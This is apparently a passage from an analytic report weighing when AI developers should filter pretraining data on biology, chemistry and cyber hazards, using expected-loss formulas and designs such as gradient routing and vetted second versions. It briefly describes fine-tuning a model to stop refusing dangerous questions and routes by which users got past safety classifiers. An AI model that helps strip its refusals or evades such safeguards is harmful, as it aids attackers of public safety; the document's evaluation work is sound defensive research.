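Steel's consistency requirement addresses the paralysis more directly. If any plausible route to a pandemic were enough to trigger the principle, it would also rule out the filter, because filtering could delay a vaccine. The developer would therefore have to demand stronger evidence, such as test results showing that a model can help an attacker. A run whose predecessor came close to the threshold would meet that standard, but the claim about vaccines would not, because no one has published a test of it.

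That removes the contradiction, but it lets a developer make the principle support a filter by never measuring what the filter costs. A fair comparison would require the developer to look equally hard for evidence on both sides and to include any increase in natural pandemics in *K*. In the example, an increase of one part in 700 would add about $190 million to *K*, roughly equal to the expected loss that the filter avoids.

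### Teaching the omitted data later

Another argument for filtering is that it keeps more choices open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. People can develop the land later if they preserve it now, but they cannot easily restore it after they have built on it. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD explains that this value arises only when there is uncertainty, the choice is irreversible, and people can expect to learn more. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, similarly recommends buying an "option" to prevent irreversible harm later.

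A developer can add knowledge to a trained model more easily than remove it. The developer could train a private copy of a filtered model on the omitted material and test the copy before deciding which version to release. The test would also help the developer estimate roughly whether the unfiltered run would have crossed the danger threshold, and would be far less expensive than a second full run.

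The earlier cost figures show what this could be worth. The filter cost $3 million to build and run, and users lost $8 million a month for eight months, for a total of $67 million. Suppose the developer spends $5 million on teaching and testing a copy, and after two months it has a clear result. If the copy is harmless, the developer releases it, and the false alarm has cost 3 + 2 × 8 + 5 = $24 million. If the copy crosses the threshold, the developer keeps the filtered model in use and pays $72 million in all. Filtering is then the cheaper choice when

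24 + 48*p* < 1,200*p*

or when *p* is above 2.1%. Without the option to restore the knowledge, the trigger would be 67/1,200, or 5.6%. A run with a 4% chance of crossing should therefore be filtered only if the developer can undo the filter later.

Some evidence suggests that a model can be taught the filtered material later. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested this on 800-million-parameter models. They trained a base model on general text without specialist material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or the programming language Lisp. They then taught each subject separately through a small set of added parameters, while mixing in general text. By their measure, this worked about as well as training separate models from scratch with each subject included.

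But each omitted subject made up only about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. A broad biology filter would remove a much larger share. Roland and colleagues caution that small sets of added parameters may lack the capacity to learn that much. A developer might have to update the whole model instead and then repeat some of its post-training.

Later training can also damage a model's other abilities. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the 650-million-parameter model's performance on non-viral proteins fell by less than a tenth of its gain on viral ones. That loss seems small, but nobody has repeated the test with a frontier language model.

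The main weakness of the option to restore filtered knowledge by retraining is that anyone else who has the weights and can find the data can do the same. A filter that resists retraining, as O'Brien and colleagues' partly did, improves security but would also hinder a developer that wanted the knowledge back. The argument is therefore strongest for a closed model with well-guarded weights, or for data that outsiders would struggle to obtain.

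It is also weaker when the uncertainty is never resolved. If tests on the restored copy are inconclusive, as they were for Claude Opus 4, the developer may never release it, and users keep losing $8 million a month. Some of those losses are also irreversible, since restoring the model's knowledge later does not help a patient who died waiting for a drug.

### Margins and independent forecasters

Toxicologists allow for uncertainty with a fixed safety margin. To set an acceptable dose for people, they take a dose that was acceptable in animals and usually divide it by 100. A developer could build in a margin by filtering at a lower predicted score. With a threshold of 80 and a 10% trigger, it should filter when the predicted score is above 67 if its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10, and above 54 if they have a standard deviation of 20. If its records show 10 but it suspects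 the true figure is 20, it needs a margin of 13 points.

The size of the margin should come from past errors in similar forecasts. Applying the toxicologists' safety factor of 100 to a 10% trigger would lower it to 0.1%, which in practice means filtering almost every run.

Separate margins can also add up to more caution than anyone intended. Suppose a run has a *p* of 3% and a trigger of 10%. One cautious analyst doubles *p* to 6%, and another doubles *L*, which lowers the trigger to 5%. Neither change alone would lead the developer to filter, but together they do. It would be better to use best estimates throughout, add one margin at the end, and record both figures so people can check the forecast later.

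Asking more forecasters helps only if they make different mistakes. If four forecasters each have a standard deviation of 10 and their errors are unrelated, their average has a standard deviation of 5. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of 7.9, and adding forecasters can't bring it below 7.1. People who use the same public tests and make the same assumptions about post-training will probably have strongly correlated errors. Dominitz and Manski point out a similar difficulty when climate scientists average several models, since all of the models may be wrong. A developer would learn more from forecasts that use different evidence, such as one based on small training runs, another based on industry trends and a third from people who have tested its previous model.

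How the developer combines forecasts can determine whether it filters. If three equally credible forecasters give 2%, 5% and 30%, the median is 5% but the mean is 12.3%. With a 10% trigger, the developer would filter if it used the mean but not if it used the median. The mean is the right figure for comparing expected losses, but it lets one forecaster who exaggerates the risk trigger filtering. The developer should therefore give more weight to forecasters who have been more accurate in the past.

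Outside forecasters also need information that only the developer has. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that companies have a reason to investigate an activity when they must show that it is reasonably safe, but may prefer not to know when regulators must show that it is dangerous. A developer that wants to train on unfiltered data should therefore have to supply the evidence for a low *p*.

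No forecaster can list every possible surprise, such as a training method that someone invents after the corpus is fixed. Dominitz and Manski suggest bounding the effect of such surprises instead of guessing what they are. In a simplified version, suppose *p* is 2.3% if nothing unexpected happens, and the forecaster allows a 5% chance of a surprise. Even if every surprise led to a crossing, *p* would be only 7.2%, so a developer with a 10% trigger could still leave the corpus unfiltered, but one with a 5% trigger could not be sure that *p* was below it.

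### Errors shared by a generation of models

A surprise is likely to affect many runs at once. Suppose five runs each have a 10% chance of crossing the danger threshold. If their forecast errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one crosses is 41%, and the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. If they share exactly the same error, all five cross with a 10% chance, and otherwise none does. The average number of crossings is the same in both cases, but the harm may differ. Five similar open models may be little more dangerous than one, whereas five crossings at different companies could overwhelm a shared safeguard, such as DNA order screening.

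One advantage of shared errors is that the first finished model provides evidence about the others. Suppose a forecast error with a standard deviation of 10 consists of a shared part with a standard deviation of 8 and a part specific to each run with a standard deviation of 6. The shared part then accounts for 64% of the variance (8² = 64 out of 10² = 100). If the first model scores 15 points more than predicted, the best estimate is that 9.6 of those points will also affect the next run. A predicted score of 60 for that run should rise to 69.6, and the standard deviation of its forecast error falls to about 7.7. With the threshold at 80, the probability *p* of crossing it rises from 2.3% to about 8.8%.

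With a 5% trigger, the developer should now filter the data for the next run. The new forecast comes too late for any model already trained on unfiltered data, so the correction is most useful when developers finish testing one model before they finalize the data for the next. Rival companies could also correct their forecasts if they told one another how far their finished models had exceeded them.

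## Policies between always and only when forecast

A forecast that improves after a run has begun comes too late to change the corpus. To reduce this problem, a developer can filter a little on every run, delay the decision, train a second version with the missing knowledge, or keep hazardous knowledge in a deletable part of the model.

### A narrow filter always, a broad one when triggered

The smallest change is to split the filter in two. The developer removes the most dangerous material from every corpus, and removes the wider subject around it only when *p* exceeds a trigger. The developer still makes both decisions before the run, but a bad forecast does less damage.

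Suppose a broad filter costs $33 million and would prevent a loss of $1.2 billion if the run crossed the threshold, while a narrow filter costs $5 million and would prevent 60% of that loss, or $720 million. These figures are invented, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports a result close to the 60%. In a model with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter had about 63% of the effect of the broadest.

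The narrow filter is worth its cost when *p* is above 5/720, or 0.7%. Adding the broad one costs another $28 million and prevents another $480 million, so its trigger is

28 / 480 ≈ 5.8%

The trigger for the broad filter on its own was about 2.8%. A missed crossing now costs $480 million instead of $1.2 billion.

Always applying the narrow filter also changes when broad filtering of every run becomes the best policy. In the main example of the decision rule, this happened once *L* exceeded 17 times *K*. With the narrow filter always in place, that limit rises to about 36 times *K*, so a mediocre forecast remains useful at higher ratios of *L* to *K*.

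Narrow filtering may work less well for language models than the protein result suggests, because web pages lack the labels found in protein databases. A narrow filter also fails if its designers choose the wrong topics. A developer that believes the worst material is gone may take less care with its other safeguards. Forecasting also becomes slightly harder, because every earlier model will have been trained on narrowly filtered data and so gives too low a baseline.

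### What developers do now

OpenAI has used something like graded filtering. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes using safety classifiers and the company's content-screening service to remove data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with other harmful content. OpenAI presents this as one extra layer and says most effective safety work happens after pretraining, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms".

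In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, the larger with about 117 billion parameters. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered their training data, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by "reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o". Reuse makes filtering cheaper because the developer spreads the one-time cost of building and checking a classifier over many runs.

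Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half their size for the open models. It had not done this for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. OpenAI probably treated the open models differently because it planned to release their weights, not because of a forecast.

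To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues trained o4-mini to stop refusing dangerous questions and compared it with the larger open model, trained the same way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the open model did about as well as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains, but added that attackers might not benefit much from training the model on more biology either.

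This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because a fact that appears in many papers will probably survive halving the dataset. It is better evidence that a mild treatment can have almost no effect, in which case the developer incurs a small *K* without reducing *L*.

Other developers disclose less. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data for its open models. The safety policies it lists cover hate speech, personal data and instructions for harmful activities, but do not name weapons knowledge separately. Maiwald and colleagues count Meta's Llama 3 (2024) among the production models whose developers filtered their data, but Meta may treat its newer models differently.

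The newest frontier example is also vague. In a summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data for the EU AI Act, OpenAI describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety", which could mean anything from removing spam to removing most of virology. In 2025, Stella Biderman told Fortune "who knows if they do it" about whether the big companies filter thoroughly, and her remark still seems fair. As far as outsiders can tell, developers that filter do so routinely, and none has described a forecast that would make its filter broader.

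### Labelling now, deciding later

A developer can also run its classifier over the whole corpus and store the scores without deleting anything. To exclude the hazardous data, it then only has to choose a cut-off, which it can do just before the run starts. If it also holds back every flagged document until the final annealing stage, it can wait to decide whether to exclude them until most of the run is over.

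Biderman thinks this kind of inspection is practical. She told Fortune that OpenAI likes to describe its data as too vast for anyone to know what it contains, and that her group wanted to show repeatedly that this is wrong. Rathi and Radford found that filtering can tolerate noisy labels if the developer uses enough compute for pretraining.

Labelling adds a small cost to every run, even when the developer deletes nothing. The rest of *K* and all of *L* stay the same. The forecast improves because the developer can test snapshots before it decides. Suppose these tests raise the hit rate from 80% to 95% and lower the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%. Default filtering then has the lower average loss only when *L* exceeds 77 times *K*, compared with 17 times before.

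A snapshot that has not yet learned from the hazard data will look too safe in tests, so the developer first has to train a copy on the withheld data, which takes time in the middle of an expensive run.

Teaching a model a subject after pretraining may also work less well than including it from the start, as two studies cited in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) suggest. Roland and colleagues saw little difference, but only for subjects far smaller than biology. A developer who waits should therefore expect the model to be somewhat weaker in the subject, even if the run turns out to be harmless.

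A labelled corpus is also dangerous in itself. Finding suitable data may be the hardest part of undoing a filter, and a developer that has sorted its whole corpus by hazard has already done it. A thief who took the flagged documents could use them to retrain any open model, so the developer should guard the labels about as carefully as the weights. Managers can also misuse the extra time, since a team close to its release date may find it easy to put the data back.

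### A second version for vetted users

Kyle O'Brien has proposed a way to filter every run while still giving specialists a model trained on the removed material. The developer trains a base model on filtered data and makes two versions of it after midtraining. The general version goes straight to post-training. The second version is first trained on the removed material, along with any other sensitive data the developer chooses to add, and then goes through the same post-training. Only people who register in advance, such as biologists, can use the second version.

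O'Brien expects the general version to suit more than 99% of users. It might cover a subject up to about the first year of a doctorate. If he is right, filtering would mostly burden a group small enough for a developer to check each member, which answers much of Wei's objection to broad filtering.

The developer filters by default, so it no longer needs a forecast before the run. Once it has a trained model to test, it decides whether to make and release the second version.

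The earlier estimate of *K* shows when this is worthwhile. It came to $67 million, with specialists losing $6 million a month for eight months. Suppose the second version costs $15 million to train and run, becomes available after two months and reaches 80% of the specialists. It saves them 0.8 × 6 × 6 = $28.8 million, so

*K* = 67 + 15 − 28.8 ≈ $53 million

That improvement is modest, but the specialists' losses were the least certain part of the estimate. If they are ten times as large as estimated, *K* is $499 million without the second version and about $226 million with it. The design is therefore most useful if the estimate badly understated how much specialists need the missing knowledge.

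Among ordinary users, the filter reduces danger as much as default filtering would. But the second version contains everything the developer removed from the first, and somebody could steal it. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of theft added $200 million to the expected loss from an unfiltered closed model that had crossed the threshold. Keeping the second version on a few well-guarded machines might reduce the chance to 1% and the added loss to $40 million. This is easier with a model that has 20,000 users than with one that has millions.

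Vetting can also fail. Contractors have used a key to access Claude Mythos Preview outside their assigned work, and a skilled attacker may have the same qualifications as a legitimate virologist.

Developers already restrict abilities to selected users by other means. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity work only to a group of testers at first, and later to more defenders. It relies on monitoring and on training the model to refuse harmful requests. Those measures restrict what Astra does for most people, whereas O'Brien's general version would lack the hazardous knowledge. Both approaches could use much the same registration system, which is a large part of the practical work.

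### Knowledge in removable parameters

Running two separate models is wasteful if few people use one of them. Researchers have therefore tried to produce both versions from a single run by confining hazardous knowledge to a small group of parameters that the developer can delete.

During training, software calculates the gradient, which is how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions. Normally the software changes every parameter accordingly, so knowledge of viruses spreads throughout the model. Under gradient routing, labels on the text determine which parameters may change.

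Shilov and colleagues tested a version of this on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. It works in five steps.

1. They reserve a small part of every layer for biology. This consists of one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 other internal units.
2. When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, it uses all its parameters to make predictions, but only the reserved ones change.
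3. On some of the other articles, they switch the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. They put the remaining articles, about 90% of those not labelled as biology, through ordinary training, since some of these may contain biology that the labels missed.
5. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

The fourth step leaks less biology into the rest of the model than it might seem to, because once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject changes them much more than other text does. Shilov and colleagues measured the leak in a separate experiment, where they tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model. They left 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would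 learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The leak was also smaller in larger models, though the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

The largest model trained on Wikipedia had 254 million parameters. After the deletion, it had less knowledge of biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and less than a strictly filtered model trained without the medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well. It kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did. Restoring its biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining, the same as for strict filtering, compared with 13 million after a common unlearning method.

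The drawback was that the model needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general knowledge. On a $500 million run, that would add $25 million to $30 million, about as much as the total cost of filtering in some of the earlier examples.

Roland and colleagues, at the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, tested a related method on larger models. For each hazardous subject, they added a module to every layer that was a tenth of the size of the layer's main processing block. When the model trained on virology, the virology module always learned, while the shared parameters learned only half the time. Letting the shared parameters learn more often would improve the model's knowledge of virology but make that knowledge harder to remove. On a fifth of the general text, they also switched on a module at random, so that the shared parameters would learn to work with or without it.

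A developer with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp can produce 16 combinations from one run by switching each module on or off. Filtering would need a separate run for each combination. Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models for comparison, and their modular model nearly matched the filtered models on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects.

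The modular model's advantage was largest when labels were missing. With half the labels removed, the filtered models were as capable in a supposedly removed subject as a model given 85% of a full ordinary training run, so the filter had hardly worked. The modular model was as capable as one given 60% of a full run. A developer that doubts its classifier therefore has a good reason to consider the modular method.

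Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, and the removal became more effective as models grew. But they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter model gave an odd result on the subject it was meant to keep. Their retraining test was also mild, with about half a million tokens per subject. They expect an attacker with much more data to recover part of the knowledge, as happens with filtering.

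A developer can switch a module off after training, so it does not need a forecast to decide what knowledge the public version should include. By testing the finished model with the virology module on and off, it can also roughly estimate whether the run would have crossed the threshold without a filter, which filtering the data would leave unknown.

But the complete model exists as soon as training ends, so the risk of theft returns. If the developer serves everyone from one model and switches modules on for approved users, every server holds the hazardous knowledge. A wrong setting could expose it to everyone, much as one disabled Anthropic's classifiers for eleven months. Keeping the modules off the public servers would be safer but would give up some of the savings. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the modules from the published files.

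Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help with a real task, and nobody knows whether post-training would mix the separated knowledge back together. Some knowledge may be too closely tied to ordinary science to separate.

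### Controlling data at its source

Every design so far leaves the hazard data available to anyone else who can find it, which can undermine the filtering. The biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 did noticeably worse on tests about the viruses their developers had left out of the training data. But that data remained public, and researchers later improved Evo 2's predictions about viruses that infect humans by training it on those viruses' genomes.

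*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments restrict access to a small amount of new data before AI developers can collect it. It proposes five biosecurity data levels (BDLs), whose numbers are unrelated to laboratory safety levels.

- BDL-0 covers nearly all biological data and carries no restrictions.
- BDL-1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes.
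- BDL-2 covers data on how viruses with the potential to cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection.
- BDL-3 covers data on how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment.
- BDL-4 covers variants, from families that could cause human pandemics, that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural forms.

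Restrictions increase with the level. They could include records of who has used the data, physical security keys and limits on bulk downloads. Researchers using the most dangerous data would run their programs in a secure computing environment instead of downloading the data, and only checked results could leave. If they trained a model there on the most hazardous data, they could not take its weights out. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

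Governments and database owners would make these decisions, so the decisions would not depend on a forecast for any particular run. Restricting the data would mainly help a filter last longer, which raises the share of harm it prevents in the formula for *L*, especially for open models. The burden would fall on scientists who have to apply for access, including those who never use AI.

The evidence for this approach is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models learned little about one virus family from data on others, but training their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. Researchers have also used sequences alone to predict how well some viruses will survive and reproduce. The higher levels are based on the assumption that laboratory measurements matter most, so the levels will need revising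 if sequences turn out to be enough.

The proposal also cannot withdraw sequences that are already public, and it does not cover papers, manuals or computer code. It would therefore do more to reduce the risk from the next generation of biological models than from a language model about to be trained on the existing internet.

### The designs compared

| Design | When the decision falls | Filtering cost, *K* | Avoidable loss, *L* | Need for an accurate forecast | New risk |
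|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter always, broad filter when triggered | Before the run | Small on every run, full when triggered | A missed crossing costs less | Somewhat lower | The narrow filter removes the wrong material |
| Label now, decide later | As late as the last stage of pretraining | Labelling on every run, the rest only if the developer excludes the data | Unchanged | Still high, but the forecast improves | Theft of the labelled hazard data |
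| Filtered base with a second version for vetted users | The filter is automatic, and the second version comes after training | Lower for vetted specialists, plus the cost of a second model | Mostly avoided for the public | Low | Theft or misuse of the second version |
| Removable parameters | After training | Slower training, but little loss for vetted users | Similar to filtering in small models | Low | Theft of the complete model, or a module left on by mistake |
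| Control at source | Before anyone assembles a corpus | Falls on researchers who need access | Filters become harder to undo | None for a single run | Slower research, or a leak from the secure store |

The second version and the removable parameters reduce the need for a forecast most, because the developer can decide after it has a model to test. The second version uses familiar training methods, so a developer could try it now. Removable parameters could cost the developer less when there are many hazardous subjects, but they would first have to work in models hundreds of times larger than any tested so far.

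Both designs lose some of their advantage if the developer plans to release the weights. The developer can publish the filtered version, but it cannot publish the hazardous knowledge and still restrict it to approved users. Scientists who need that knowledge would have to use a version on the developer's servers, and those who chose an open model because their data is confidential would have to accept all the filtered version's limitations.

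## Biology, chemistry and cyber in late 2026

The leading developers already treat their largest models as having crossed some danger thresholds, so they no longer need a forecast for those. OpenAI has placed its leading models at the High level in biology and chemistry since July 2025. In September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cyber, which is the level above High.

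Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This appears to be its most recent decision. The card's summary gives no comparable level for cyber, though Opus 5.5 matched or beat Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test Anthropic reported.

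Anthropic's CB-1 label is a cautious assumption. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It had made the same assumption about Claude Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to a less capable line of models. Anthropic also wrote that which side of a threshold a model is on matters less once the necessary protections are in place, so it may discuss the question in less detail. That makes sense for choosing safeguards, but a developer that stops measuring whether its models cross thresholds won't have the results it needs to check its forecasts.

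### When both policies filter every flagship

If a developer's last flagship reached CB-1 and its next one will be more capable, the crossing probability, *p*, is close to 1. That is high enough to set off any ordinary trigger, so forecast-triggered filtering removes the hazard data from every flagship run, as default filtering does.

When *p* is 1, the forecast doesn't affect the decision, because the condition *pL* > *K* becomes *L* > *K*. The developer only has to judge whether the harm the filter prevents outweighs its drawbacks. The two policies match only if it does, because otherwise the trigger never fires. Jerry Wei's objection to broad filtering concerned this comparison, so a better forecast would not have answered it.

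OpenAI's record also raises a question about *L*. The company removed weapons data from GPT-4o's corpus and reused the same filters for its open models. If it has kept using them, they did not stop its later models from reaching the High threshold in biology and chemistry, though unfiltered versions might have been even more dangerous.

### Where the policies still differ

The two policies can still lead to different filtering decisions for thresholds that no model has reached, small models, and open-weight developers that trail the frontier.

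CB-2 is an example of a threshold that models have not yet crossed. A developer that already filters its flagships because of CB-1 needs a forecast of CB-2 only to decide whether to filter more broadly. Test scores are a poor basis for that forecast. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated chemical and biological tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic judged it the weaker model based on other evidence. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. A broader filter may also achieve little at this level, because a well-funded team with trained scientists can supply the missing papers to the model.

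Small models have a lower *p*, but filtering them also costs less, since few virologists would choose a small model over a flagship. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can reuse its existing filter for $1 million, hardly any specialists use the model, and *L* is $100 million. Filtering is then worthwhile if *p* is above 1%, and the forecast could cost more than the filter.

For open-weight developers, the lag behind closed models makes forecasting easier. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap was somewhat wider on longer simulated attacks.

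If the gap stays at four to seven months, open models will match Astra's cyber ability between about January and April 2027. An open-weight developer choosing data in late 2026 for a flagship it plans to release in spring 2027 should therefore assume that *p* is high. It can base that estimate on tests of finished models, while a frontier developer has to predict the abilities of a model more capable than any yet built.

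The number of competitors limits how long the filter is useful. The earlier estimate of $16 billion for *L* assumed that attackers could use an open model for several years. Suppose that means four years, and a rival releases an equally capable unfiltered model after four months. The filter then matters for only a twelfth of that time, so *L* falls to about $1.3 billion. The trigger for a $33 million filter rises from 0.2% to 2.5%, which is still far below the forecast probability for a run that is almost sure to cross the danger threshold.

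### Biology

The case for filtering is strongest in biology. In experiments on small models, filtering removed much of the hazardous knowledge with little measured loss of other capabilities, and a pandemic could do enormous harm.

For closed models, the evidence favours a narrow filter on every flagship run. The case for a broad one depends on how often attackers get past the other safeguards. In the earlier example, a narrow filter cost $5 million and a broad one cost $28 million more. If attackers have a 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the narrow filter prevents a loss of $7.2 million on a run that crosses, and the broad one prevents only another $4.8 million. With *p* close to 1, the broad filter becomes worthwhile once that chance exceeds about 0.6%. If the broad filter's extra cost is ten times as high, the chance has to exceed about 6%.

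Nobody outside the companies knows the true figure. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biology safeguards that it had applied to Claude Fable 5, while Opus 5 had only the same protections as an older model. The expanded safeguards should lower the chance of success for anyone whose requests the classifiers screen. But some routes bypass the classifiers, such as the contractor platforms that Anthropic left uncovered for eleven months, and those routes could easily push the overall chance above 0.6%.

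The filter may also prevent less of the harm than the 30% assumed in that example. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the people in Anthropic's five worrying biology cases were working scientists. The company banned their accounts but could not say that they intended harm. Filtering hinders novices more than it hinders scientists like these, who have the papers and know how to use them. The scientists might even qualify for a second, fuller version of the model.

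Measurements of the danger will improve slowly. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, but detecting one in biology would typically take slow, costly laboratory work. Steph Guerra of the think tank Rand points out that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean having someone build a weapon. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says scientists have not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology.

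For open-weight models, the evidence favours broad filtering by default. With *L* at $16 billion, even a $375 million filter is worthwhile on a run that is almost sure to cross the danger threshold. The answer would change only if the share of harm that the filter prevents fell from the assumed 10% to about 0.2%.

That could happen, however, if attackers can restore the knowledge with little additional training. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld the training signal for individual skills from models of chess, Othello, molecular notation and web text, among others. One chess model was never explicitly trained to respond to check, but it ranked the legal responses almost as well as a model that was. When they later trained the models on the withheld data, the models learned the skills from a small fraction of the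 data an untrained model would need, and that fraction shrank as the models improved at everything else. A 7-billion-parameter language model regained a withheld programming language in the same way.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that larger filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones of the same size, because Marosi and Antal measured how much data a model needs to catch up. A larger model could be further behind and still need less data to recover, which is a problem for open-weight releases because users can train them further.

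Marosi and Antal also found that models learned a control rule much more slowly than the withheld skill, though the two were equally difficult. This suggests that a model recovers a skill quickly when it fits with what the model already knows. Virology fits closely with the rest of biology, so it may be easy to recover, though chess moves and programming languages are much tidier subjects than laboratory work. The most useful result for a developer may be that the delay in larger models was predictable from smaller ones. If the same holds for virology, a developer could estimate before a training run how long its filter would delay a skill.

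Models that look up information while they work are a further problem for filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* studied models without this ability, and the researchers warn that filtering may be less effective on the protein models that retrieve related sequences as they make a prediction.

### Chemistry

There is much less evidence on chemistry alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic assess it together with biology and filtering studies have rarely studied it separately. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 has a brief section on chemical evaluations and safeguards, but its results sections on weapons risk are all about biology.

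A few results concern chemistry alone. Amazon's Nova Premier did worse on WMDP's chemistry questions than on its biology questions, though the two sets may differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues' filter caused no significant loss of ability in harmless chemistry. Marosi and Antal's work on molecular notation comes closest to testing whether a model can recover withheld chemistry skills, but a model would need far more than the ability to read and write such notation to help someone make a nerve agent.

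Chemistry probably differs from biology most in the size of the harm. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on three Tokyo commuter rail lines during the morning rush hour. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands. Unlike a virus, sarin does not copy itself, so the damage depends on how much the attackers can make and spread.

If the worst plausible chemical attack does $20 billion of damage, a thousandth of the figure for a pandemic, and everything else stays the same, *L* for the closed model falls from $1.2 billion to $1.2 million. A separate chemistry filter that costs $5 million would not be worthwhile even if the run were certain to cross the danger threshold. For the open-weight model, *L* falls from $16 billion to $16 million, and the same filter is worthwhile when *p* exceeds about 31%.

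The evidence for closed models therefore favours leaving most chemistry in the corpus and relying on classifiers. A developer that already filters biology could also filter out the most dangerous chemical material if the drawbacks are very small. Chemists outside weapons-related fields would notice a broad filter most. Toxicologists would notice it less on a model such as Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic still bars toxicology on that model (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

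For open-weight models, a narrow chemistry filter makes sense on training runs likely to reach a level such as CB-1. Most flagship runs are now likely to reach that level, so here too the forecast matters mainly for smaller models.

The number most likely to change these conclusions is how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success. The example assumes 2 percentage points, a figure taken from biology, and there seems to be no chemistry trial comparable to the one with novices in a biology laboratory. If the true figure were 10 points, *L* for the closed model would be $6 million, and the $5 million filter would be worthwhile for a run more than 83% likely to cross the danger threshold.

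### Cyber

Filtering pretraining data may help less in cyber, because models seem to gain much of their attack skill after pretraining. The best example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3.

According to Moonshot's account, summarised by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's hacking ability rose steadily as the company increased post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the midtraining data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot removed both but kept general coding tasks.

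It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The released model solved 81.0% within three attempts, and the version without the cuts solved 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

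The score rose by 47.7 points with the cuts and would have risen by 57.2 without them, so they prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. General training produced the rest. The cuts look more effective when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but that would not much hinder an attacker who can try many times.

All of these scores come from Moonshot, and its test may be easier than a real attack. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but NIST, the American standards agency, reports that the model never reached the same goal in 41 tasks on ExploitBench, a separate test of exploit writing. The hint or the three attempts may explain the difference.

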